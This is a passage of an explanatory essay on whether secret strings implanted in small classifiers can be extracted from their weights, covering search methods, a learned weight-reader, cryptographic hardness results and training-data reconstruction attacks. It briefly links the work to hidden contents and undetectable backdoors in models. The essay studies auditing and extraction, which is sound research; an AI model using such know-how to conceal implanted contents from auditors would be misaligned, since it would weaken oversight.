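**Neuron reading** takes candidate strings from the weights. If a first-layer neuron responds mainly to one secret, its weights should be high where that secret has a 1 and low where it has a 0. The program therefore writes a 1 for every weight above a threshold and a 0 for every weight below it. Since the right threshold is unknown, it tries them all. For a neuron with the weights 2.1, −0.3, 0.8 and −1.5, this gives the candidates 1111, 1110, 1010, 1000 and 0000. For neurons in later layers, the program first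 multiplies the layers' weight matrices together, ignoring the activation functions. The experimenters applied neuron reading only to the ReLU and ReLU² networks. They tested the candidates directly and also used them as starting points for hill climbing with two-bit moves.

For each method, they counted how many of the 16 secrets were among the strings it found. They did not subtract wrong guesses, reasoning that anyone could run the network on the candidates and keep the 16 with the highest logits. This is reasonable because the halo is so small that a secret the search finds will nearly always be among those 16.

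### What the searches recovered

The table gives the average number of secrets, out of 16, that the best search recovered.

| Activation function | Balanced, 1 layer | Balanced, 2 layers | Balanced, 3 layers | Near-miss, 1 layer | Near-miss, 2 layers | Near-miss, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16 | 4.25 | 2 |
| ReLU² | 16 | 16 | 14.5 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Bilinear | 14.75 | 14.75 | 12 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
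| SwiGLU | 16 | 13.75 | 9.5 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With balanced training, the best search recovered at least 9.5 of the 16 secrets at every depth, so most of what a single-output classifier has memorised can be recovered. Near-miss training made little difference to networks with one hidden layer, and all 16 secrets could still be recovered from most of them. The searches failed only when near-miss training was combined with extra layers.

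The two strongest methods were hill climbing with two-bit moves, and neuron reading followed by hill climbing. GCG and gradient-then-sign were consistently weaker. Neuron reading without search found about five secrets in the one-layer networks and at most 0.5 in the others.

The experimenters say that recovery in the deeper near-miss networks fell to about the level of random guessing in some cases. Guessing would find about 0.3 secrets, and the searches did no better than that on the bilinear and SwiGLU networks. On the ReLU networks, however, the searches found 4.25 secrets with two layers and 2 with three, roughly 13 and 6 times the chance rate.

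The smallest figures tell us little. All the averages are multiples of a quarter, which suggests that there were four networks of each kind. In that case, 0.25 means one secret found across four networks, and 0.5 means two. The experimenters also report only the best of several methods, which makes a lucky hit more likely. I would not read anything into the difference between ReLU² at 0.5 and SwiGLU at 0.25.

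The failures also depend on the computing budget. With fifty times as much computing, anyone could run every 28-bit string through the network and recover all 16 secrets. On the hardest networks, the experiment found only that elaborate searches did no better than guessing within the original budget.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the near-misses themselves. Secrets made up half of the training strings in the balanced regime and a much smaller share in the near-miss regime, so the two regimes differ in more than the strings the network learned to reject. A cleaner comparison would hold the share of secrets constant. The effect of depth is also unclear, because the deeper networks had narrower layers.

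### A network that reads weights

The experimenters then tried training a model to extract the secrets instead of designing a method themselves. They trained thousands of MLPs, each on its own set of 16 secrets. They used these MLPs as training examples for a weight-reader, a transformer that takes an MLP's weights as input and outputs guesses about its secrets. They tested the weight-reader on MLPs that were not in its training data.

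The weight-reader receives one token for each neuron, containing the neuron's incoming weights, its added constant and its RMSNorm scaling factor. A label marks the neuron's layer. A 64-bit MLP with three hidden layers of 128 neurons becomes 385 tokens, including one for the output. An encoder of 16 transformer layers processes all the tokens together, so it can combine information from many neurons.

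An MLP computes exactly the same function if two neurons in the same layer swap places and keep their connections. The experimenters therefore shuffled the neurons and rescaled some of the weights in ways that cancelled out, which gave the reader many equivalent versions of each training example.

After the encoder, a decoder turns each token into a "slot", which is a guess at one whole string. For every bit position, the slot gives a probability that the bit is 1. If slot s gives probability p_sj to bit j, and there are S slots, the reader's probability for an n-bit string x is

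$$Q(x)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\;\prod_{j=1}^{n} p_{sj}^{\,x_j}\,(1-p_{sj})^{1-x_j}$$

This is the same as picking a slot at random and tossing a separate weighted coin for each bit. Having many slots is essential because each can represent a different secret. A single slot would have to average 16 unrelated strings, which would leave most of its probabilities near one half.

The training loss is the average negative log-probability of the true secrets x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽¹⁶⁾:

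$$L=-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\ln Q\!\left(x^{(k)}\right)$$

A perfect reader would divide its slots equally among the secrets and give each a probability of 1/16, for a loss of ln 16, or about 2.8. A reader that had learned nothing about a list of 64-bit strings would give every possible string a probability of 2^−64, for a loss of about 44.4.

The experimenters scored the reader by listing the strings to which it assigned the highest probability and counting the secrets among the first 16, and among longer lists of up to 1,024. Discarding wrong guesses takes little extra computing, because running the MLP on 1,024 candidates takes only about 1% of the computing that the reader uses to produce them.

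### Did the reader do better than search?

The next table compares the average number of secrets that the reader and the neuron-based methods recovered.

| MLPs | Neuron reading | Neuron reading plus hill climbing | Reader, top 16 | Reader, top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-bit, 1 layer | 2.17 | 15.74 | 7.17 | 10.47 |
| 34-bit, 3 layers | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 64-bit, 3 layers | 1.51 | 1.68 | 1.82 | 3.28 |

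In their summary, the experimenters compare the reader's 1.82 secrets on the 64-bit MLPs with "≈0" for the searches. That comparison omits the two neuron-based methods, which they also class as searches. In its top 16 guesses, the reader found 0.14 more secrets than neuron reading plus hill climbing. Its lead is more convincing in the top 1,024, where it found nearly twice as many. On the other two kinds of MLP, neuron reading plus hill climbing did better than the reader.

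On the 64-bit MLPs, neuron reading found 1.51 secrets per MLP on average, nearly all of them from the first layer. That layer has 128 neurons, and each yields 65 candidates, for a total of 8,320. The chance that 8,320 random guesses would include even one secret is less than one in a hundred trillion. So a few of the secrets can be read almost directly from the weights of single neurons, though most cannot.

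On the one-layer MLPs, hill climbing raised the average number of recovered strings from 2.17 to 15.74, so a rough guess from a neuron's weights was usually close enough for the search to find the string. On the 64-bit MLPs with three layers, it raised the average only from 1.51 to 1.68.

The reader's losses on individual secrets are similarly uneven. On the 64-bit MLPs, the easiest secret in each list had an average loss of 8.5, equivalent to a probability of about one in 5,000. The hardest had a loss of about 40, so the reader had obtained only around 6 of its 64 bits. Counting only fully recovered strings misses this partial information, which could be useful to someone who also had a strong prior.

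The 34-bit secrets were harder to extract than the 64-bit ones, even though there are far fewer possible 34-bit strings. The 34-bit MLPs had half as many neurons per layer and trained for half as many steps, and only the 64-bit runs gave the secrets extra weight in the training loss. Any of these differences might have affected the difficulty of extraction, so the results don't show the effect of length alone.

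The 34-bit reader also overfitted. As training went on, it recovered more secrets from the MLPs it was training on, but the number it recovered from new MLPs peaked and then fell. More training examples might reduce the overfitting, but they would not obviously be enough, since even on its training examples the reader's top 1,024 guesses included only about 0.38 secrets out of 16 on average. For the hardest secrets in each list, its average loss was about 26, worse than the 23.6 it would have scored by treating all strings as equally likely.

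### The cost and limits of learned extraction

The experimenters gave each search 40 times the computing that the reader uses to process one MLP, but this comparison leaves out the computing used to create the reader. For the 34-bit reader, they trained 19,200 MLPs for 20,000 steps each on batches of 512, which comes to about 197 billion string presentations. There are only 17 billion strings of 34 bits, so someone who wanted the secrets of one MLP could find them all by brute force with much less computing. Training a reader makes more sense for someone with many similar networks to examine, or with strings too long for brute force.

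The method also requires a good deal of prior knowledge. The reader was trained on MLPs with the same architecture and training procedure as the test MLPs, and all of them had the same number of secrets, of the same length. The experimenters compare it to the introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues, who also trained on many models whose hidden contents they had chosen. Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapter also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways, but the secret-string experiment includes no comparable test.

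A better reader might recover more secrets. The experimenters chose a decoder that produces all the bits of a string at once because they hoped to work out what method the trained reader had learned, but they did not succeed. A decoder that wrote one bit at a time, with further computation in between, might have been more accurate. In preliminary tests on one-layer MLPs, readers with several encoder layers could recognise secrets that didn't resemble any single neuron's weights, and the number recovered was still rising beyond eight layers. This suggests that some secrets are spread across neurons and take many steps to put together.

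One reader for the 48-bit MLPs applied the same encoder layer 16 times, to test whether extraction could work by repeating a single operation. It found 5.25 secrets in its top 16 guesses, compared with 7.17 for the reader with 16 different layers. Applying the layer 32 times reduced the count to 3.35, so the reader had not learned a procedure that keeps improving its guesses.

General-purpose language models may be able to read some weights without special training. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators claim OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out from a network's weights that the network played the video game Pong. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks Astra probably has this ability only because it trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same. Recovering 64 random bits is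 also a different task from recognising a familiar game, because random bits have no familiar pattern.

The experimenters conclude that ordinary training with near-misses can implant secrets that "resist detection". "Resist extraction" would be more accurate, because nobody tested whether an auditor who hadn't been told about the secret list could tell that the network had one. The evidence for resistance to extraction comes from one informal, unreviewed piece of work that covers a few search methods and one design of reader. The code is public, so other researchers can check the results and try stronger methods.

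The experimenters doubt that extraction is the right goal for real language models, whose developers usually have the training data and mainly need to know how a model will behave on other inputs. They propose giving a weight-reader both the secrets and the weights, and training it to predict which other strings the network will wrongly accept.

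## Why can a string be easy to check but hard to find?

Checking a string takes one run of the network, whether or not the searches can recover its secrets. Networks differ in how much their weights, or their logits on wrong strings, reveal about the right ones. A few networks small enough to work out by hand show this difference.

### One neuron

Suppose a neuron multiplies four bits by the weights +1, −1, +1 and +1 and adds up the results. For the string 1011, the sum is 1 − 0 + 1 + 1 = 3. For every other string it is 2 or less, so with a threshold of 2.5 the neuron accepts only 1011.

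Anyone who can see the weights can find the string by writing 1 for each plus and 0 for each minus. Someone who sees only the sum can find it almost as easily. Each wrong bit lowers the sum by exactly one, so hill climbing works from any starting string. For a neuron of this kind with 64 inputs, this would take at most 65 runs of the neuron.

This works only if the searcher can see the sum. If the neuron subtracts 2.5 and applies ReLU, it outputs 0.5 for 1011 and 0 for every other string. A searcher with black-box access can then only guess, but one with white-box access can still read the signs of the weights.

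### Several partial checks

A two-layer network can accept the same string without any single neuron encoding all of it. In the example below, x₁ to x₄ are the four bits, and each first-layer neuron outputs 1 if it detects a forbidden pair of values and 0 otherwise.

| Neuron | Forbidden pair |
|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | bits 1 and 2 both 1 |
| max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) | bits 1 and 2 both 0 |
| max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1) | bits 2 and 3 both 1 |
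| max(0, 1 − x₂ − x₃) | bits 2 and 3 both 0 |
| max(0, x₃ − x₄) | bit 3 is 1, bit 4 is 0 |
| max(0, x₄ − x₃) | bit 3 is 0, bit 4 is 1 |
| max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₄) | bits 1 and 4 both 0 |

The output neuron adds the seven results and subtracts the total from 0.5, so the logit is positive only if a string contains no forbidden pair. The first six neurons rule out every string except 1011 and 0100, and the seventh rules out 0100. Each neuron excludes only four of the 16 possible strings, so someone reading the weights has to combine the checks to find 1011.

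Hill climbing can now fail. The string 0100 is wrong in every position, but it contains only one forbidden pair, and no single flip reduces that number. The search also gets stuck at 0101, 0111, 1000 and 1100. Allowing it to flip two bits at once lets it escape from 0111 and 1000, which are two bits from the secret, but not from the other three.

### How near-misses can flatten the slope

In the secret-string experiment, training determines whether a network's logit rises as a string gets closer to a secret. Suppose a network has to recognise one 64-bit secret, and its logit depends only on how many bits of a string match the secret. The table gives three possible forms for that dependence.

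| Matching bits | Gentle slope | Steep slope | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −9 | −315 | −5 |
| 48 | −1 | −155 | −5 |
| 60 | 5 | −35 | −5 |
| 63 | 6.5 | −5 | −5 |
| 64 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The gentle slope is good enough for balanced training, because random strings match in about 32 positions and get clearly negative logits. But it does badly on near-misses. A string with 63 matching bits gets a logit of 6.5 when the right answer is "no", so its loss is about 6.5.

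The steep slope and the plateau both fix this, and neither has a loss above 0.007 on any string, so training favours one over the other very little. Hill climbing still needs only 65 runs to find the secret on the steep slope, but on the plateau the logit gives no guidance until the search happens to try the secret itself.

So training on near-misses rules out a gentle slope and allows a plateau, but doesn't guarantee one. This fits the experiment, where near-miss training made secrets hard to recover only from networks with more than one hidden layer. The extra layers may have combined partial checks, though nobody has traced this in the trained networks.

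### How wide does the slope have to be?

A slope that covers only the last few bits can still help if the strings are short. Suppose hill climbing succeeds whenever it starts within r bits of a secret and fails otherwise. If the search tries s random starting points on a network with 16 secrets of n bits, the expected number of secrets it finds is

$$16\left[1-\left(1-\frac{V_r}{2^{n}}\right)^{s}\right],\qquad V_r=\sum_{k=0}^{r}\binom{n}{k}$$

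where V_r is the number of strings within r bits of a given secret. For 28-bit strings, one pass over all the bits takes about 28 runs, so the experiment's budget of 5.4 million runs pays for roughly 190,000 starting points.

| Reach of the slope (28-bit strings) | Strings within reach of each secret | Expected finds out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 29 | 0.3 |
| 2 bits | 407 | 4.0 |
| 3 bits | 3,683 | 14.8 |
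| 4 bits | 24,158 | 16.0 |

A reach of one bit is equivalent to the plateau, because a search that starts one bit away from the secret will try the secret anyway. Such a search finds about 0.3 secrets, no more than sampling strings at random. Searches on the deeper near-miss networks found between 0.25 and 4.25 secrets, which corresponds to a reach of one or two bits in this simple model. The comparison is rough, because real logits also have local optima and the experimenters used several kinds of search.

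With 64-bit strings, 5.4 million random samples would find about 5 × 10⁻¹² secrets on average. Hill climbing with the same number of evaluations would find only about 3 × 10⁻⁹ if the slope extended three bits from each secret, although that is enough to find nearly everything at 28 bits. To recover ten of the 16 secrets, the slope would have to extend about 15 bits.

### The worst case

Each partial check in the four-bit example involves two bits. There is a fast method for solving any set of two-bit checks, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Solving a set of three-bit checks is called 3-SAT, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every such set.

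3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. It is also NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that finding an input that gives a chosen output from a ReLU network is NP-hard too. They turned each three-bit check into a neuron that outputs 1 if the check fails, much like the neurons in the example. Since a network accepts any real number as an input, they also had to exclude inputs such as 0.4. For this they gave each input x two further neurons, with a combined output of

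$$\max(0,\tfrac12-x)+\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$$

When x lies between 0 and 1, this equals ½ only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The network adds these terms for all n inputs and subtracts 1 for every failed check, so its output is n/2 only for a bit string that passes every check. Anyone who could quickly find such an input for every network of this kind could quickly solve 3-SAT. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues contained a mistake at this step, because its method for excluding values between 0 and 1 let some through.

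The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. With more layers, it holds when the weights and constants take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). Sälzer and Lange say that real networks easily meet these conditions. But NP-hardness means only that no fast method works for all of them, so a particular network may still be easy to search. Most of the one-layer networks in the secret-string experiment were easy to search.

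The problem becomes easy when a network has few ReLU neurons. Each neuron is either on or off, and fixing which ones are on makes the network linear, so standard methods can quickly find a suitable real-valued input. But k neurons allow up to 2^k on-off patterns. The 64-bit MLPs have 384 hidden neurons, so each could have up to 2^384 patterns, far more than the 2^64 strings.

### Random weights

Worst-case networks may be very unusual, so it helps to consider random weights too. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) studies problems of this sort. The simplest amounts to a single neuron with m random weights, where the searcher sets each input to +1 or −1 to bring the weighted sum as close to zero as possible.

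Checking an answer takes one addition. Very good answers exist, with sums that shrink roughly as 2^(−m). The best known fast method, from 1982, repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, and its sums shrink only as about 2^(−log² m), ignoring constants. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove that no fast method can reach 2^(−log^(3+ε) m), for any ε above zero, if certain problems about lattices are as hard as they seem. (Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and much of modern cryptography relies on the same kind of assumption.)

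A single neuron can therefore be easy or hard to satisfy, depending on the target sum. Making the sum as large as possible only requires matching each input's sign to that of its weight, but bringing the sum very close to zero can be infeasible. The proof does not apply directly to the secret-string networks, which have trained weights and accept strings that somebody chose in advance.

### Checking a password without revealing it

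Cryptographers have tried to design programs that anyone can inspect and run without learning the one input they accept. *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (Canetti, 1997) introduces the problem with a newspaper puzzle. Alice wants to print a short code beside her puzzle so that readers can check their answers, but the code must not help anyone solve it.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, but that isn't quite enough to hide a string. A function can be hard to reverse as a whole and still reveal half the bits of its input. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it also reveals when two people have chosen the same password.

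Canetti therefore adds randomness. In one version, Alice takes a large prime p of a suitable kind and a random number r, and prints

$$a=r^2 \bmod p,\qquad b=a^{h(x)} \bmod p$$

where x is the answer and h is a hash function, which turns any text into a number of limited size. A reader with a candidate y calculates a^h(y) mod p and compares it with b. With p = 23, r = 5 and h(x) = 3, Alice prints 2 and 8. A reader whose answer hashes to 4 gets 16, so the answer is wrong. If p has hundreds of digits, this check is still quick, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to work out the exponent from a and b.

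If a strong version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard assumption about such powers, is true, the printed numbers help readers no more than an editor who tells them whether each guess is right. Readers can still try one answer after another, so if the answer is "yes" or "no", they need at most two attempts.

*On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) constructs a program designed to accept only one n-bit string, the secret. The construction uses a permutation that is easy to apply and hard to undo. The programmer applies it to the secret 3n times, each time picking some of the resulting bits at random and recording whether they contain an odd number of 1s. The program stores these records, repeats the steps on any string it receives, using bits in the same positions, and accepts the string if all the records match. For a 64-bit secret there are 192 records, so a given wrong string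 has a 1 in 2^192 chance of matching them all.

Wee guarantees that if an attacker can work out a yes-or-no fact from the program, they could work it out almost as well by only running it, given a little extra advice. This guarantee depends on the very strong assumption that no program of reasonable size can undo the permutation on more than a tiny number of its 2^n possible inputs. Wee has no strong intuition about whether the assumption is true, but shows that this type of construction needs something like it. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) obtains a similar program from different assumptions, including that there is a general method for making equivalent programs indistinguishable.

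Neurons can act as logic gates, so a ReLU network can carry out any of these programs. If the assumptions hold, there are networks of manageable size that anyone can inspect in full and still be unable to find the string they accept. Formal results on undetectable backdoors use similar assumptions.

### The Jane Street puzzle

The trading firm's hand-built network shows what this is like in practice. According to Jane Street, a student called Alex solved the puzzle by starting at the output and working backwards. The last two layers compare 16 bytes with 16 fixed targets. For a byte v and its target t, they calculate

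$$\max(0,v-t-1)-2\max(0,v-t)+\max(0,v-t+1)$$

which is 1 if v equals t and 0 for any other whole number. The final neuron adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its output is positive only if every byte matches. Alex could read the targets from the network's constants, but he still had to find an input that produced them.

He first wrote the whole network as a set of equations and inequalities and gave it to a solver, which ran without finishing. He then reduced the network from roughly 2 million nodes to 75,000 by merging the many nodes that only copied a value forward and others that were duplicates, but the solver still did not finish.

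Next, he calculated the range of values each node could take. Many nodes could only be 0 or 1, so he restated the problem as a logic puzzle with 200,000 true-or-false variables. After a day, a program designed for such puzzles had reduced these to 20,000, but it got no further.

Alex then realised that the designers might have built in a function meant to be irreversible. The layer widths followed a pattern that repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function. He ran some strings through the network, compared the values near the end with the outputs of several common hashes, and found that they matched MD5. He also spent days investigating a bug that gave wrong hashes for inputs longer than 32 characters, but it was accidental and did not help him reverse the function.

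By now Alex knew what the network computed and which hash the input had to produce, but nobody has a practical way to recover an unknown input from its MD5 hash. (MD5 is insecure for some purposes because people can construct two inputs with the same hash, but that is a different problem.) He found the answer by guessing, using hints in the puzzle that suggested two lower-case English words separated by a space. A list of the 10,000 most popular words had failed, but a longer list contained the answer.

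A list of 10,000 words gives 100 million ordered pairs, and a list of 100,000 gives 10 billion, or about 2^33. There are 2^128 possible MD5 hashes. Identifying MD5 let Alex check each guess with less computation, because he no longer had to run the enormous network, but the prior that the answer was a pair of words made the number of guesses manageable. If the answer had been 16 random bytes, he would still have had 2^128 candidates, even with the same understanding of the network.

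### Turning a membership test into an extraction method

*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) gives a general theorem in which an attacker who can tell members from non-members recovers training data, also by guessing from a list. Suppose the n training examples are drawn at random from a list of N = n²/δ candidates, where δ is a small number and the attacker has the list. The attacker runs a membership test on every candidate and keeps the ones that pass.

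The test must very rarely accept a non-member, because most of the candidates are non-members. Levi and Dagan require a false-positive rate of about δ²/n². For 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the list has 100 million candidates and the test may accept only about one non-member in 10 billion. The attacker can then expect about 0.01 false positives over the whole list. If the test identifies half of the true members, the attacker recovers about 500 examples and probably nothing else.

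A secret-string classifier is a nearly perfect membership test. It accepts all 16 secrets and, at least in the networks that the experimenters checked exhaustively, almost nothing else. If the secrets came from a known list of 25,600 strings (16²/0.01), anyone could recover them by running the classifier on each string. If the secrets are uniformly random 64-bit strings, the list contains all 2^64 possibilities, so the same method becomes a brute-force search. A better test wouldn't help, because the number of runs depends on the length of the list.

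Levi and Dagan also describe a case where the attacker does not have to try every possibility. The training examples are long lists of positive and negative numbers, and the model must estimate their average direction. The possible examples fall into a manageable number of categories, each with an enormous number of members. Within a category, the positions form blocks, and all the numbers in a block have the same sign.

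An accurate model's estimate is slightly correlated with most of its training examples. The attacker can take a weighted sum of the estimate over one block to work out which sign the training example had there. Repeating this for each block gives one complete candidate per category, which the attacker then tests. The method is fast because the attacker can recover each example piece by piece, as with the single neuron with weights +1, −1, +1 and +1, whereas a logit with a plateau gives no information about individual bits.

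This second result applies to a very different setting from the secret-string networks. It covers a simple kind of learning problem without local optima, and the number of positions in each example must grow at least as fast as n⁸, where n is the number of examples. For 16 examples, that is over four billion positions before counting constants, compared with 64 bits in a secret string. The hard data source can also differ from one learning method to another. Levi and Dagan show that this is unavoidable when the amount of training data is over 100,000 times the maximum that their extraction result allows for the same accuracy, because a method could then recognise data from any one publicly known source and return a prepared answer. They note that their results do not show that any particular trained model is vulnerable.

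### Do trained networks hide strings as well as a hash does?

No one has proved whether the deeper near-miss networks are hard to invert or the search methods are too weak. The known hardness results cover worst-case networks, networks with random weights, and functions designed to be irreversible.

The fact that gradient descent can easily train a network to recognise secret strings is no evidence that a similar search can easily extract them, because the trainer and the searcher have different information. During training, the secrets appear with the label "yes", so each step can raise the logit at those strings. The searcher has no labelled secrets and has to calculate gradients at strings that are almost certainly wrong. On a plateau, those gradients give no useful direction. Similarly, being able to store the hash of a password you know doesn't make it easy to recover an unknown password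 from its hash.

There are better reasons to suspect the methods. MD5 mixes its input through 64 steps, and Jane Street used about 2,500 layers of weights to implement it, whereas the secret-string networks have at most three hidden layers. The 64-bit networks also fall short of Canetti's standard, which allows no partial information to leak. Neuron reading recovered a few secrets outright, and the weight-reader obtained about 6 bits of even the hardest ones, which is enough leakage that cryptographers would consider a hash broken.

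A leak of 6 bits from a 64-bit string still leaves 2^58 candidates, or about 3 × 10^17, so most of a network's secrets can remain safe in practice even if it fails the cryptographic standard. For the hardest secrets in the 34-bit networks, the reader's results show no sign of a leak. The results for the 64-bit networks suggest that better methods would recover more of the strings, but not that they would recover all of them.

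With a good hash, each extra bit in a random secret doubles the work of finding it. If the work of extracting strings from trained networks grew much more slowly with length, that would be strong evidence that the networks don't hide strings the way a hash does. The existing experiments can't show how fast the work grows, because they varied other things along with the length of the strings.

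## How have training examples been recovered from a classifier's weights?

Most of the searches in the secret-string experiment were for inputs with high logits. Researchers had already tried this approach, called model inversion, on image classifiers. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied it to a face-recognition model. They chose one person's class and used gradient descent to adjust an input image until the model gave that class a high probability. The resulting image can resemble the person, but it is not a training photograph, as Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*. It combines features the classifier associates with the class, so it looks like the training data only if all members of the class look alike.

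Haim and colleagues tried model inversion on networks they had trained on 500 small images, such as photographs of animals and vehicles. They produced 40,000 images from different starting points and settings, and most were similar, blurry pictures, probably class averages. A network that has learned what animals have in common can give its highest output to an image that exaggerates those features, even if no training photograph looks like it. Secret strings have no features in common, so a search for high logits can find the training examples themselves.

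To recover particular photographs, Haim and colleagues instead used an equation that links the final weights to the training data.

### The weights as a sum over training examples

Let Φ(θ; x) be the output of a network with parameters θ on an input x, and let each label y be +1 or −1. The gradient ∇Φ(θ; x) gives the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. Every step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of this gradient for each training example, so the trained weights equal the initial weights plus a long sum of gradients. It is hard in general to recover the examples from this sum, because the weights were different at every step. For some networks, the sum becomes much simpler as training goes on.

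The network must be homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its parameters by a number α multiplies its output by a fixed power of α. For example, in a ReLU network with three layers of weights and biases only in the first layer, doubling every parameter makes the output eight times as large. Training must also use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−q), where q = yΦ(θ; x) is positive when the network classifies x correctly.

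Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights always lower the loss further, so the weights keep growing and only their proportions settle down. As the weights grow, the training examples contribute more and more unequally. An example's share of each step is roughly proportional to e^−q, so an example with q = 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with q = 10. Eventually, almost all of the change comes from the examples with the smallest q, which are the ones the network comes closest to getting wrong. This smallest value is called the margin, and the examples that have it are "on the margin".

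Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that the proportions of the weights tend towards a solution, in a limited sense, of the maximum-margin problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

This asks for the smallest weights that put every example on the correct side by at least 1. The sense is limited because the theorem guarantees only a KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), which satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a solution but may not be the best one. Besides the constraint itself, the KKT conditions are

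$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_i=0\ \text{ unless }\ y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)=1$$

The first of these, the stationarity equation, expresses the network's weights as a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples, all computed with the final weights. The multiplier λ_i is example i's weight in this sum, and it is zero for every example not on the margin.

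A network with one hidden layer shows what the equation implies. Suppose neuron j has incoming weights w_j and outgoing weight v_j. For an input x_i that activates the neuron, the gradient of the output with respect to w_j is v_j x_i, and for any other input it is zero. The stationarity equation then gives

$$w_j = v_j\sum_{i\,:\,x_i \text{ activates } j}\lambda_i\,y_i\,x_i$$

The incoming weights of each neuron are a blend of training images. Different neurons respond to different images, so a thousand neurons can provide many different blends of the same images. A single neuron's weights usually show only a mixture, but using all the neurons together may make it possible to separate the images.

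### Solving for the images

The attacker knows θ and has to find the images and multipliers. Haim and colleagues start with m random images and m random multipliers, and label half of the images +1 and half −1. They keep the network fixed and use gradient descent on the images and multipliers to minimise

$$L=\Big\lVert\theta-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i y_i\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i)\Big\rVert^2+5\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(-\lambda_i,0)+L_{\text{prior}}$$

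The first term measures how badly the candidates account for the weights. The second penalises negative multipliers, and the third penalises pixel values outside the permitted range. The attacker does not need to know the exact number of training images, n, but the number of candidates, m, should be at least 2n. There are then enough candidates with each label however the training images are divided between the labels, and the spare ones can take a multiplier of zero.

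The gradient of a ReLU network contains step functions, which are flat almost everywhere and so give gradient descent no slope to follow. Haim and colleagues therefore replaced the steps with smooth curves when they calculated how to move the candidate examples.

They first tried the method on 20 points around a circle, with alternating labels. Starting from 100 random points, it recovered all 20 with a little noise, whereas model inversion recovered seven.

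Haim and colleagues then trained networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, labelled as vehicles or animals, and on 500 MNIST handwritten digits, labelled as odd or even. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, which gives about 4.1 million parameters for the CIFAR-10 images. After a million passes through the data, the networks correctly classified every training image, 77.6% of new CIFAR-10 images and 88.0% of new digits. The researchers ran the attack 100 times on each network with different settings, producing 100,000 candidate images per network.

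### How many images did it recover?

To match candidates with training images, Haim and colleagues used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The 45 best matches they displayed from each network closely resembled the originals, apart from some noise. In a follow-up paper, *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues counted a reconstruction as good if its SSIM with the original was at least 0.4, because nearly all pairs scoring that high looked alike to a person. By that standard, they recovered 40 of the 500 training images from a similar two-class network.

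This way of counting requires the training set. For each training image, the researchers searched all the candidates for the closest ones, and averaged them if several were about equally close. An attacker without the training set would have 100,000 pictures, many of them noise, and could not pick out the good ones this way.

I think there is convincing evidence that the weights contained the images that were reconstructed well. Those images were on or near the margin, as the theory predicts. With so many candidates, some could resemble training images by chance, but we wouldn't expect chance matches to follow that pattern.

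When Haim and colleagues displayed the first-layer weights as pictures, at most three or four of the 1,000 neurons resembled a training image. Reading individual neurons had also found only a few of the secrets in the 64-bit networks. In the image networks, combining information from all the weights made it possible to recover many more examples.

The attack worked even when some of the theorem's assumptions were not met. It succeeded on a network with added constants in every layer, which is not homogeneous, and on networks trained in small batches or for only 10,000 passes. But it worked best when the first layer's initial weights were unusually small. With ordinary initial weights, the reconstructions were poorer, even from networks trained on just 10 or 50 images. Haim and colleagues could not make the attack work on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and are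 much more common in practice.

### More classes and other losses

Buzaglo and colleagues extended the method to networks with several classes. The KKT conditions for these networks involve how far the correct class's score exceeds each wrong class's score, so writing them out in full requires a multiplier for every pair of an image and a wrong class. The search failed with that many unknowns. The attack worked when they kept only the highest-scoring wrong class for each image, which left one multiplier per image.

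Researchers recovered 101 training images from a network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images in ten classes, and 40 from a network trained on 500 in two classes. The difference probably arises because more images lie on the margin when there are more classes. Its size is uncertain, because in another set of experiments with 500 images, the ten-class network gave more than six times as many good reconstructions as the two-class one. The ten-class network in the first comparison also classified only 32% of new images correctly.

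The maximum-margin theorem doesn't cover losses such as squared error, but weight decay leads to a similar equation. Suppose the trainer adds a penalty of ½c‖θ‖² to the total loss. When training has converged, the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, so

$$\theta=-\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \Phi}\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i)$$

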